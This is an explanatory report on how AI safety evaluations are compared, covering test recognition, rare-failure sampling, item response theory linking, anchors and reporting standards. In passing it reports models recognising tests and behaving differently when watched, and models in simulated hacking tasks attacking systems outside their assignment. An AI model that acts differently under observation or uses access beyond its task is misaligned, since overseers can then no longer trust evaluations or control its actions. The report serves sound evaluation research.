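Scheming tests check whether a model will deceive or sabotage, and reward hacking tests check whether it will cheat. The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-like format. Being able to spot a test when asked is also different from thinking about it unprompted. The overall rate of 26.8% for scheming tests comes mainly from one large sabotage test, where the rate was 44%. Several of the other scheming tests had a rate of zero.

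These figures measure recognition but not how much it lowers the failure rate. Recognition probably doesn't explain the poor forecasts from Challenging Prompts, because those prompts also came from real conversations. Selection seems a more likely explanation.

Newer models may be better at recognising tests. In September, OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer on the tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. This suggests that test recognition doesn't explain the improvement, although a model could recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

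Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such awareness in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo said the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

### What a random sample misses

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. But a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A forecast of zero therefore doesn't rule out failures that are rare but serious, such as help with a biological weapon.

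Another reason deliberate misuse is hard to forecast is that attackers change tactics after each refusal, whereas the simulation keeps the old conversation fixed and generates one new response. People may also attempt attacks with a more capable model that they never tried with its predecessor, and past traffic will not contain those.

Hard suites can put a model in these situations on purpose. OpenAI gave Astra and Sol some of the most difficult problems in a hacking benchmark and planted a tempting shortcut, which was to attack a system outside the assigned task. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. In the simulated coding work, the rates of severe misbehaviour were 0.135% for Sol and 0.063% for Astra. Sol did worse in both, but neither the size of the rates nor the gap between them transferred. The hard suite revealed a weakness in Sol that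 would have been easy to miss by looking only at everyday work.

Astra's clean result on that suite did not carry over to another one. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected its actions.

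Improving on hard items can also help in deployment. OpenAI reports, in an account of safeguards for long-running models, that it built adversarial tests from real incidents and that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in production. The account gives no figures for this benefit, so its size is unclear.

Williams and colleagues suggest combining the strengths of both approaches by sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails 1% of those and none of the rest. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one failure. A sample of 50,000 risky conversations would contain about 500, and multiplying that sample's failure rate by 1/1,000 would give a precise estimate of the rate in traffic, 1 in 100,000. The correction works only if the tester knows how much more likely each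 conversation was to be included than it would have been in a random sample. If a suite keeps past failures without recording this, testers can't use the method to convert its failure rate into a rate in traffic.

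## How can results from different test suites be put on one scale?

Exam boards write new questions every year because candidates may have seen the old ones, but universities still need to compare candidates from different years. Statisticians therefore convert scores from one exam to the scale of the other. They call this equating if the exams were designed to have the same content and difficulty, and linking if they weren't. The linking formula multiplies each score by one constant and adds another, like the formula that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Safety suites nearly always need linking because they are rarely designed to match.

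### Three designs

The tester can create the overlap that linking needs in three ways:

- Common items. The new suite includes some items from the old one. These anchors have a difficulty on each scale, and comparing the two sets of difficulties gives the conversion.
- Common models. Some models take both suites, and the tester compares their two sets of abilities.
- Joint calibration. The tester puts all the responses in one table, leaves a cell empty where a model didn't take an item, and fits everything at once. This produces a single scale, but only if shared items or models connect the parts of the table.

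School exams often include some of the same questions in different versions to put scores on one scale, since few pupils sit two versions and those who do may learn something in between. A stored language model doesn't learn between tests, and rerunning it on a new suite takes little compute.

Shared models can also link two scales more precisely than shared items can. Suppose the scales differ only by a shift. Ten shared items, each calibrated on 30 models in each evaluation, would give the shift with a standard error of about 0.18. Ten shared models, each answering 100 well-matched items from each suite, would give a standard error of about 0.09, because each shared model supplies 200 responses and each shared item only 60.

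Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) used this design on a large scale in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. Calibrating thousands of items together would have taken too much computation, so they split each benchmark into parts of at least 100 items and calibrated the parts separately. They then linked the parts through more than 3,000 models that had answered every item.

The design stops working when a developer withdraws the old models or changes them under the same name. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, estimated the abilities of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. In order of release, the estimates were 0.79 (March 2023), 0.99 (June 2023), 0.02 (November 2023) and −0.63 (January 2024). The paper dates the last version to January 2023, and so describes an improvement followed by a decline. A tester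 who used "GPT-3.5" as the only shared model, without recording the version, could get the shift wrong by as much as 1.6 units.

Downloaded open models won't change, but they may be too weak to help. A model three units below the difficulty of a suite's items fails about 95% of them, and each item provides less than a fifth of the information that a well-matched item would.

### A mean–sigma link

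The mean–sigma method finds the conversion from the averages and standard deviations of the anchors' difficulties. Suppose the anchor items have a mean difficulty of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2 on the old scale, and −0.3 and 0.8 on the new one. The stretch *A* has to turn a spread of 0.8 into a spread of 1.2, and the shift *B* has to make the means agree:

*A* = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5

*B* = 0.5 − 1.5 × (−0.3) = 0.95

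θ_old = 1.5 × θ_new + 0.95.

A model at 1.0 on the new scale is therefore at 2.45 on the old one. It is safer than an earlier model at 2.0 on the old scale, but comparing the raw numbers would rank it as less safe.

The tester converts difficulties the same way as abilities, but divides discriminations by 1.5. An item with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1.5 on the new scale therefore has *b* = 0.95 and *a* = 1 on the old one.

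### One bad anchor

Now suppose there are ten anchors, and one of them leaks. Developers train their new models on it, and its difficulty on the new scale falls by two units. The other nine anchors behave as before. The damage depends on which anchor leaked:

| Leaked anchor | Conversion | Model at 1.0 moves to | Model at −1.0 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5θ + 0.95 | 2.45 | −0.55 |
| An average one, from −0.3 to −2.3 | 1.2θ + 1.10 | 2.30 | −0.10 |
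| A hard one, from 0.7 to −1.3 | 1.55θ + 1.27 | 2.82 | −0.27 |

In the second row, the leaked anchor is an outlier that increases the spread of difficulties on the new scale. The stretch falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the gap between any two new models shrinks by a fifth. In the third row, the spread hardly changes, but both models look safer than they are. On an old item with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1, the first model's predicted failure rate would be 14% instead of 19%.

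A single bad anchor is fairly easy to find. In the second row, the faulty conversion places the leaked item at −1.66 on the old scale, but its difficulty in the old calibration was 0.5. Most of the other anchors would fall within about half a unit of their old difficulties. Dropping the outlier and recalculating restores the correct formula.

If all the anchors leak, there may be no outlier. For example, if each one becomes half a unit easier on the new scale, the shift rises from 0.95 to 1.7 and the model at 1.0 moves to 3.2 instead of 2.45, but the ten anchors remain perfectly consistent with one another. The tester can check for this by running some old models, trained before the leak, on the new suite's fresh items. This gives a second link between the scales, which should match the first if the anchors are sound.

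### When a link is valid

Besides stable anchors, a valid link requires that both suites measure the same ability. The mean–sigma method can't check this, because it uses only averages and standard deviations and will produce a formula for any two suites. For example, models' ability to refuse harmful requests on HarmBench had a correlation of about −0.7 with their ability to answer harmless ones on OR-Bench-Hard. Linking these benchmarks through shared models would place a model one standard deviation above average on HarmBench at one standard deviation above average on OR-Bench-Hard, although its expected position is about 0.7 standard deviations below average. A plot of the shared models' two abilities would show the problem. Since safety benchmarks measure at least two separate abilities, a tester needs a separate link for each.

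The overlap also has to be large and varied enough. A single shared item can show how far to shift one scale to match another, but not how much to stretch it. *Rating the Raters* (2026) linked two scales for hate speech, one built from people's ratings and one from language models' ratings, by matching the difficulty of one rating question about sentiment. The comments' rank correlation across the two scales was 0.916, which is evidence that people and models judged them alike. It isn't evidence that the link was right, because shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the comments on it.

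Errors also build up when links form a chain. If each year's suite overlaps only with the previous year's, and each link has a standard error of 0.2, a comparison across five links has a standard error of about 0.45 from the linking alone.

Even without leaks, a calibration can become outdated as models change. Li and colleagues calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from about 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16, depending on the length of the test. When they instead held out the Mixtral family, whose architecture differs from most of the others, the error stayed at about 0.1. These errors are differences between the ability estimated from a short adaptive test and the ability estimated from the full set of questions. If newer models had found all the questions easier for reasons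 unrelated to ability, both estimates would probably have shifted together, and this comparison would not have revealed the change.

### The same prompts in ten languages

Leaks and translation are two causes of differential item functioning, where an item is harder for some models than for others of equal ability. A translated prompt may not be as hard or as easy as the original, so the pair may not work as a common item, even though every prompt in a translated suite has a counterpart.

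Zhang and colleagues investigated this with 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. They ran every prompt ten times on 61 model configurations (16 models at various randomness settings), which produced about 1.9 million responses. Their formula extends the two-parameter model:

P(safe) = σ(*a*ᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (*b*ᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ)]).

- θⱼ is model *j*'s ability in English, and δⱼₗ is how much safer or less safe it is in language *l*.
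- *b*ᵢ is prompt *i*'s difficulty in English.
- γₗ is the extra difficulty that language *l* adds to every prompt.
- τᵢₗ is the extra difficulty of prompt *i* in language *l* that the other terms don't explain. This is the differential item functioning.

Responses alone can't separate γ from τ, because the predictions are the same whether Thai is one unit harder overall or every Thai prompt has its own extra unit of difficulty. The researchers therefore needed anchors, meaning prompts whose τ they could assume to be close to zero in every language.

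The usual way to find anchors is to start with all the items, drop those that function differently, and repeat. This left no anchors among the moderately difficult prompts, because nearly every prompt functioned differently in at least one language. Zhang and colleagues instead chose the 40 prompts whose item parameters differed least between English and the other languages, and allowed their τs to vary slightly.

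They tested this method on simulated data, where they knew which prompts were sound. The table shows the share of the 40 chosen anchors that actually functioned differently:

| Prompts that function differently | Random choice | Half easier, half harder | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 40% | 40% | 2% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 4% | 60% |

The method worked well when the shifts went in both directions, even if half the prompts were affected. When all the shifts went in the same direction, it eventually did worse than choosing at random, because it looks for prompts that agree with one another, and prompts that have shifted together also agree. Leaks cause one-sided shifts, since training on an item rarely makes it harder. With a mix of shifts resembling the real data, 9% of the anchors were bad when a quarter of the prompts were affected,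 and 27% when half were.

In the real data, 44% of non-anchor prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili were harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Some of the largest shifts came from bad translations. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", so a model that answered the harmless question could be marked as unsafe. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers examined 30 of the most extreme cases with perfect translations, and in 12 they found a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a racial slur specific to the United States.

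Unsafe responses were sometimes less common in languages with less training data. For 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 from Grok, the failure rate was highest in English. Grok failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For these configurations, the English failure rate was therefore not a lower bound for other languages.

Leaving τ out of the formula made predictions of hidden responses worse, lowering the area under the ROC curve from 0.940 to 0.888. The full formula also did fairly well (0.875) at predicting responses in a language it had not been fitted on. But for an unseen family of models, it did slightly worse (0.834) than using each prompt's average failure rate in each language (0.863). Estimates of how prompts behave across languages may therefore be less reliable for a new developer's models.

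### Suites that never repeat an item

Some testers generate new items for every evaluation, which protects against leaks but leaves the suites with no items in common. If the generator is unchanged, the tester can treat two suites as random samples from the same population of items and compare their results without conversion, allowing for chance differences in difficulty. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1, the gap in average difficulty between two suites of 100 independent items each has a standard error of 0.14.

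Truong and colleagues tried to predict each question's difficulty from its text. They collected the results of 172 language models on 217,268 questions from 22 datasets, including safety benchmarks. They used an existing language model, Llama 3 8B, to turn each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, then fitted a linear formula that converted these numbers into a difficulty on the Rasch scale. They could then estimate a new question's difficulty without any model having to answer it.

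On held-out data, the difficulties predicted from text were about as good at predicting responses as difficulties estimated in the usual way. The usual estimates had an average area under the curve of 0.83 on hidden responses.

The researchers then trained a second model to write questions of a chosen difficulty. They rewarded it when the predicted difficulty of its question was close to the target. At the final stage it wrote 64 candidates, and they kept the one whose predicted difficulty was closest to the target. The average gap between target and prediction was 0.12 on training data and 0.15 on test data.

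The 0.15 error is relative to the predictor's difficulty estimates, not to how hard models found the questions. A real error of 0.15 would be small, since with *a* = 1 it changes a model's chance of failing an item by less than four percentage points. But the real error could be much larger, because training a generator to satisfy a predictor, and then picking the best of 64 attempts, also favours questions that appear to match the target difficulty only because the predictor misjudges them.

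Truong and colleagues ran a better test, using real responses. They generated two sets of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions, one with a Llama model and one with a Mistral model. They gave these and the original questions to 35 language models and calibrated all three sets jointly. For the eight models kept out of the calibration, ability on the original questions correlated at about 0.81 with ability on either generated set. If the true correlation is 0.81, about a fifth of pairs of models would change order between the original and generated questions. With only eight models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.96.

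Whether a calibration still holds for a new generator depends on how the new items differ from the old ones. If every new item is half a unit harder than its text suggests, all models will appear half a unit less safe, and generating more items won't correct this. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a correction for a constant gap in difficulty, but it works only if the tester can measure the gap.

Sometimes results from two test suites can't be put on one scale. Gemini 3 Pro wrote two sets of reasoning questions, one with guidance about Gemini 2.5 Flash's weaknesses and one without, and the five tested models ranked differently on each. Stretching and shifting the scores preserves the models' order, so if the change in ranking was real and not due to wrong answer keys, no such link could reconcile the two sets.

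A tester who changes generators should therefore run some stored models on items from both. Ten models with 100 items from each generator are enough to estimate a shift fairly precisely, and a plot of the models' abilities would reveal a large change in their ranking. Predicted difficulties are more useful for choosing which items to try than for replacing these runs.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

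All of these methods need responses to individual items, which many developers don't publish. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) showed how to link benchmarks from overall scores. The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures general capability, not safety.

The method treats a whole benchmark as if it were one item. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *k* is

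σ(α_*k*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*k*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and α is the slope. A benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard questions has a shallow slope, since its average score rises slowly as models improve.

Ho and colleagues jointly calibrated 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the model-by-benchmark table was empty. To keep enough overlap between benchmarks, they dropped models with scores on fewer than four. They fixed the scale's arbitrary origin and unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

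The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which is only roughly true. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The method also gives a benchmark twice the weight if someone splits it into two similar halves, even though the responses are the same. Ho and colleagues suspect that it also overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

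Despite this, the index agrees closely with other measures of capability. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between it and an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, used the index and then repeated the analysis with two other scales. The two main results it rechecked kept the same direction.

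Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results can change the scores of old models. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported index scores of 161 for Claude Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. A later Epoch AI table listed them at 162.5 and 161.7. A rise of about 1.5 points equals more than a month of progress at the frontier, which has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. Anyone who compares a score from an old article with one from the current table could mistake such a rise for a difference between models.

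The scores in the later table are still uncertain. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8 and almost entirely overlaps the one for GPT-5.5 Pro. Scores are much less certain far from the two fixed models. StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small 2023 model, scores 54, with an interval from 33 to 72.

A safety version would need a separate index for each ability, and more overlap between different developers' tests than there is now.

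### AILuminate's reference models

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, avoids latent scales and compares failure rates with those of a reference system. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced its safety benchmark, which covers 12 categories of hazard. The reference is a composite of the two open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that do best on the benchmark. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* and its results pages define the grades:

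| Grade | Share of responses that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference system's |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times |
| Poor | More than 3 times |

This is a common-model design with a single reference point. If a new version of the test is harder, the reference system should also fail more often, so the grade partly adjusts for difficulty. The adjustment would be exact if a change in difficulty multiplied every model's failure rate by the same number. But the ratios between models shrink as items get harder, which can change the grades. Here all items have *a* = 1:

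| Model | Easy suite, *b* = −2 | Hard suite, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, θ = 1 | 4.7% | 50% |
| θ = 0 | 11.9%, or 2.5 times: Fair | 73.1%, or 1.46 times: Good |
| θ = 2 | 1.8%, or 0.38 times: Very Good | 26.9%, or 0.54 times: Good |

Both models get the same grade on the harder suite, although they are two units apart. Ratios work much better when failures are rare for every model, because the ratios then stay nearly constant as difficulty changes.

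The threshold for Excellent has no reference system. It allows fewer than 12 violations on the official test's 12,000 prompts, and it would be harder to reach on a harder set of prompts.

The grades also depend on which models serve as the reference. If small models that fail half as often replace the current pair, a system that matched the old reference will fail twice as often as the new one and drop from Good to Fair without having changed. That suits a grade meant to reflect the current state of the art, but grades from different years aren't comparable unless MLCommons also reports results against the old reference.

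The MLCommons benchmark has some protection against leaks. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the first full version had 12,000 public practice prompts and another 12,000 private prompts for the official test. Developers can train on the practice prompts, but this shouldn't make particular official prompts easier unless the two sets are very similar.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models were graded Good or Very Good under ordinary use, but all the tested models became less safe when the prompts included jailbreaks. MLCommons now uses the same grading scale for tests in French and Chinese. A grade of Good means the same level of safety in French and English only if the reference system is equally safe in both languages, and the ten-language study gives little reason to assume that it is.

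## What should a safety evaluation report?

Testers rarely publish what a reader needs to link two suites, and they often leave out simpler details too. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited 101,843 published results from 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the prompt template, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

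### Ten entries

A safety evaluation needs to report ten items for others to be able to compare its results. A tester who has run and calibrated a suite already has most of them.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The intended item population | It defines what the failure rate is an estimate of |
| How the tester generated and filtered the items, and against which models | A filter makes a suite harder, especially for the models used in it |
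| Raw counts, with the number of seeds | Readers can work out their own error bars and spot tiny categories |
| The model's version and settings, and the attempts per item | A 1% chance of failure becomes 63% over 100 attempts |
| The judge's errors on each model | A judge that errs more on one model can reverse a ranking |
| The spread of difficulty and discrimination | It separates a hard suite from an unsafe model |
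| Ability on each dimension, with its standard error | One total can hide a trade-off, such as strictness against helpfulness |
| The calibration cohort | It sets the zero and the unit of the ability scale |
| The anchors | They connect the scale to other suites |
| Each severe failure, described separately | An average gives a recipe for a weapon the same weight as a rude joke |

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 has a good example of the second entry. Gray Swan built its prompt injection benchmark from attacks that people submitted to public competitions, keeping 1,804 that worked well across the target models. Anthropic leaves the models targeted in the competitions out of its comparison, explaining that they usually do worse on the benchmark because people tailored their attacks to them. Readers can make the same correction elsewhere only if they know which models the attackers worked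 on. However, the omitted models are mostly older ones, which could have linked the new benchmark to earlier versions.

The same card shows why evaluations should record their settings. In earlier cards, Gray Swan had labelled some runs of Claude models "without thinking", but a change in the default had left thinking on, so readers had been comparing the wrong settings.

### A specimen

Here is the format filled in for an invented model, Heron 2, on an invented suite, Harbour. Every item has a discrimination of 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, but in a real suite discrimination would vary between items.

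| Entry | Heron 2 on Harbour |
|---|---|
| Intended population | Jailbreak attempts by people seeking help with a serious crime |
| Generation and filtering | An attacker model wrote one prompt from each of 1,000 seed requests. The tester kept the 200 that an older model, Wren 1, failed |
| Raw counts | 61 failures on 200 items from 200 seeds (30.5%). No failures on 15 extra items that every model in the cohort passes |
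| Settings and attempts | Version of 3 August, default reasoning, no separate safety filters, one attempt per item |
| Judge error | People relabelled all 200 responses. The judge had flagged two safe ones and missed two unsafe ones |
| Difficulty and discrimination | Mean difficulty 1.0, standard deviation 1.0. Discrimination 1.0 |
| Ability to refuse harmful requests | 2.0, standard error 0.20 |
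| Ability to answer harmless requests | 0.5, standard error 0.25, from 33 wrongful refusals on a separate suite of 150 items |
| Calibration cohort | 60 models from 15 developers, released between January 2025 and June 2026. Heron 2 is not among them |
| Anchors | Ten stored open models, which also took the reference suite that defines the scale |
| Severe failures | One: a workable method for making a toxic gas |

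The standard error of 0.20 combines two sources of error. With only 200 responses, Heron's position relative to Harbour's items has a standard error of 0.17. The link from Harbour to the reference scale has a standard error of 0.11, and √(0.17² + 0.11²) is 0.20. A tester who left out the link's error would make comparisons with other suites look more precise than they are.

Most readers will want a failure rate rather than an ability. Suppose a public institute maintains two reference populations on the same scale. Plain 2026 consists of direct requests for help with serious crimes, with a mean difficulty of −3. Jailbreak 2026 wraps such requests in well-known jailbreaks and has a mean difficulty of 0. Difficulties in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Heron has an ability of 2.0, so its expected failure rate is 1.1% on Plain 2026 and 15.5% on Jailbreak 2026.

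Suppose a reader wants to compare Heron with Plover 1, another invented model. Plover's developer tested it on a different suite, Lantern, whose mean difficulty is −2, three units below Harbour's. Plover failed 28 of 400 of these easier items, or 7%, so the raw rates make it look more than four times as safe as Heron. Its ability to refuse harmful requests is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.25.

| | Heron 2 | Plover 1 |
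|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on its own suite | 30.5% | 7.0% |
| Ability to refuse harmful requests | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Expected failure rate, Plain 2026 | 1.1% (0.7% to 1.6%) | 2.8% (1.7% to 4.5%) |
| Expected failure rate, Jailbreak 2026 | 15.5% (11% to 21%) | 30% (22% to 40%) |
| Ability to answer harmless requests | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Heron's estimated ability to refuse is 1.0 higher than Plover's. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.20² + 0.25²) = 0.32, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6. Heron is very probably better at refusing harmful requests, despite its much higher failure rate. Plover is probably better at answering harmless ones, so which model is "safer" depends on how much weight the reader gives each ability.

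The other entries show what could still undermine this comparison. If Heron were a retrained version of Wren 1, Harbour might exploit weaknesses the two share, and Heron's ability would be estimated too low. If Plover's report gave no judge errors, some of its 28 failures could be false alarms. If Lantern's developer had used a different calibration cohort with no anchors, a reader couldn't subtract one ability from the other.

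### What current guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts, which cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, and invites comments until the end of March. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, still linked to the draft rather than a final version.

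The NIST AI 800-2 draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as totals, treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice, and asks for qualified claims. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports all three. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, with each task usually tried five times. It notes that one model may fail the same tasks every time while another with the same average fails different tasks on each run. A developer can fix or block a known set of failures much more easily, so the comment recommends that reports include the variation between runs for each task. It also asks for the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

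The international guidance recommends always using the same scoring criteria and judge for every model in a comparison, but it allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out the most a model can do. It also recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. However, it does not cover adversarial testing or tests of how models tend to behave, and most suites that produce safety failure rates are of these two kinds. It also does not cover the interpretation of results, which includes comparing those rates.

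NIST's statistics report, AI 800-3, helps with error bars for a single benchmark. NIST still lists how to compare or combine results from different evaluations as an open question.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and makes ten recommendations. Four overlap with the specimen: listing the risks the benchmark leaves out, defining what it measures, recording the exact versions of the model and judge, and accounting for uncertainty. A fifth is to use severity scales and justify them properly. Two more are to draw on real conversations and to combine failure rates with estimates of how common such requests are in real use. In the paper's illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in the risk estimated this way. The other three are to search for unforeseen risks, treat known machine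 learning problems as safety problems, and revise benchmarks with the people they affect.

None of the ten covers item difficulties or anchors. Yet Yu and colleagues give a reason to use anchors when they observe that thermometers agree because their scales have fixed points, such as the freezing point of water. Stored models and secure items could serve as fixed points for safety suites.

For suites of hard prompts, such as OpenAI's, the failure rate is often far above the rate in deployment. This doesn't fit their suggestion to treat a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and add a safety margin.

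*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) makes the most demanding proposal. It argues that evaluators should publish the content of every item, the test conditions, each model's responses and the scores in a standard format. To show that this is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

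They also show what such data can reveal. One task in bAbI, an older benchmark, is meant to test simple deduction with questions like "If wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, what is Emily afraid of?" When they grouped the items by which models got them right, nearly all the items with the answer "wolf" were in one group, and all those with the answer "sheep" were in another. So the models' scores depended partly on which animal they tended to name, and overall accuracy could not have shown this.

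Readers could calculate many of the specimen's entries themselves from a full release. But they couldn't recover the population the tester had in mind or the prompts a filter removed, so the tester has to report both.

### Anthropic's audit scores

Anthropic runs an automated audit of each new Claude model, in which an investigator model puts it through simulated scenarios and a judge model scores its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the absolute scores on some dimensions reflect the mix of scenarios and are hard to interpret. It concludes, "Scores are thus valuable primarily for comparing between models."

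Anthropic gives the same advice in its June card for Mythos 5 and its card for Fable 5.1 later in the year. The advice is sound for models in the same card, which went through the same scenarios with the same judge. It doesn't cover comparisons between cards, and the details suggest readers shouldn't make them. The list of scenarios grew from about 1,450 in June to 1,600 in July and 2,100 in the Fable 5.1 card. The judge also changed, from Mythos Preview in June to Mythos 5 in July. If a score fell between two cards, the cause could be a safer model, milder scenarios or a more lenient judge.

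Anthropic gives a clearer warning for some of its other tests. The Fable 5.1 card states, under its results on election integrity and on malicious coding, that the figures for older models differ from those in previous cards because the evaluations have changed.

Anthropic already has most of what it needs to link the audits. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 appear in both the June and July comparisons, so they could serve as shared models, and many of the scenarios may have carried over. If Anthropic published each model's score on each scenario, identifying scenarios by code instead of text, outsiders could estimate how much the scenarios and the judge had changed. They would need a version of item response theory for graded scores, since the audit isn't scored pass or fail. With only two shared models, they couldn't tell from the overall averages whether a change in the scale affected all models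 equally.

In Anthropic's June card, two investigator models ran the scenarios, and switching between them never turned a significant lead for one tested model into a significant lead for another. Publishing the same check for the old and new judges would make comparisons across cards much more reliable.

### Abilities and ordinary readers

Few people outside the field will know what an ability of 2.0 means, and many will misread it. A minister or a hospital manager can't be expected to learn item response theory to choose a model.

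A report should translate the ability estimate into expected failure rates on named populations, as in the specimen, and put these rates first. Reuel and colleagues similarly offer one view of the same evidence for researchers and another for policy readers.

But a translated rate can also mislead. "1.1% on Plain 2026" will soon become "fails 1.1% of the time" in a headline, although hardly any ordinary conversations contain requests like those in Plain 2026. The institute would also have to choose the populations, and its choice affects how large a gap looks. Heron and Plover are less than two percentage points apart on Plain 2026 but about 15 points apart on Jailbreak 2026.

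The rate for Plain 2026 is also an extrapolation. The tester measured Heron on hard items and used the logistic curve to predict its failure rate on items that are four units easier on average. If some of Heron's failures are random slips that have little to do with difficulty, the true rate on easy items will be higher than the curve predicts. The tester can easily check this by running Heron on 300 randomly chosen items from Plain 2026, where the curve predicts about three failures. If Heron fails ten, the tester should stop using the prediction and report the measured rate.

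### Openness without leaks

Publishing test items lets developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Keeping everything secret prevents this, but then nobody can check the results.

A tester can avoid much of the problem by publishing a response table without the text of the prompts. The table has a row for each model, a column for each item, and "safe" or "unsafe" in each cell. The tester also publishes each item's difficulty, discrimination, category and seed. Outsiders could then refit the statistics, measure how strongly the results cluster by seed, and look for items that are unusually hard for one developer's models. They could also compare two models by counting the items that only one of them failed. A set of anchor items would stay secret and appear in every edition of the suite.

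A response table is not enough, because some faults are visible only in the text of the items. Chouldechova and colleagues had to read the prompts in an old jailbreak study to discover that many weren't harmful. A response table would have shown only that models often "failed" those items. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests compromises, such as giving verified researchers access to the items or publishing them after a fixed delay.

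Secure anchors don't stay secure forever, either. Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the prompts to the developer's servers. Contracts can forbid the developer from keeping them, but outsiders can't easily confirm compliance. As a precaution, testers can retire some anchors each year and publish them, so that outsiders can at least judge their quality afterwards. Government testers can also hold the items themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

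Besides the risk from training, there is a risk of misuse. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) note in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft, that evaluation results which help a user choose a model can also help malicious actors. A public list of the jailbreaks that work on Heron would be an example. Removing the jailbreak text makes the table far less useful to attackers, though they could still use it to see which categories to try.

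### Developers with only one model

Calibration requires responses from dozens of models, and a small developer may have only one model and little money to run others. A requirement to calibrate could leave safety reporting to the largest companies.

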